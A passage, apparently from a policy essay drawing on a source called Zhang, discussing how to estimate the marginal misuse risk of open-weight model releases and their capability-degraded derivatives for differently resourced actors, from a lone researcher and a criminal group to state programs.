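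However, people can be skilled in some areas and not in others. One example in Zhang is a graduate researcher in microbiology who works alone, with less than $1,000, little experience of AI and several months available. Another is a criminal group of five people who use AI well and have at least $50,000, but who know little about their target and want results within a week. A derivative that had lost planning ability but kept its facts would be much less useful to the researcher, who already has the knowledge and mainly needs help with planning. It would be almost as useful as before to the criminals, who mainly need the knowledge. A discount based on a general test such as MMLU-Pro could therefore be wrong for both.

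The discount should be small for most skilled groups, because they can compare derivatives, repair the best one and repeat tasks whose results they can check. It should cover only the loss on long tasks that remains after these steps, which the evaluator should measure using as many tries as the group's resources would allow. If nobody has measured this loss, it is safer to assume the parent model's score.

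A state with its own AI specialists can avoid most losses and may train the model further for the task, so even the parent model's score could be too low. But such a state already has other models and its own experts, so the release may add little to what it can do. That is a reason, separate from lost capability, to lower the estimate of marginal risk.

States also differ in how much they would gain from an open-weight release. Zhang notes that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its closed model Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Such a state may be able to hire people to modify and repair an open-weight model, and so lose as little of the model's capability as a stronger state would. If it has no comparable model of its own, it would gain much more from the release.
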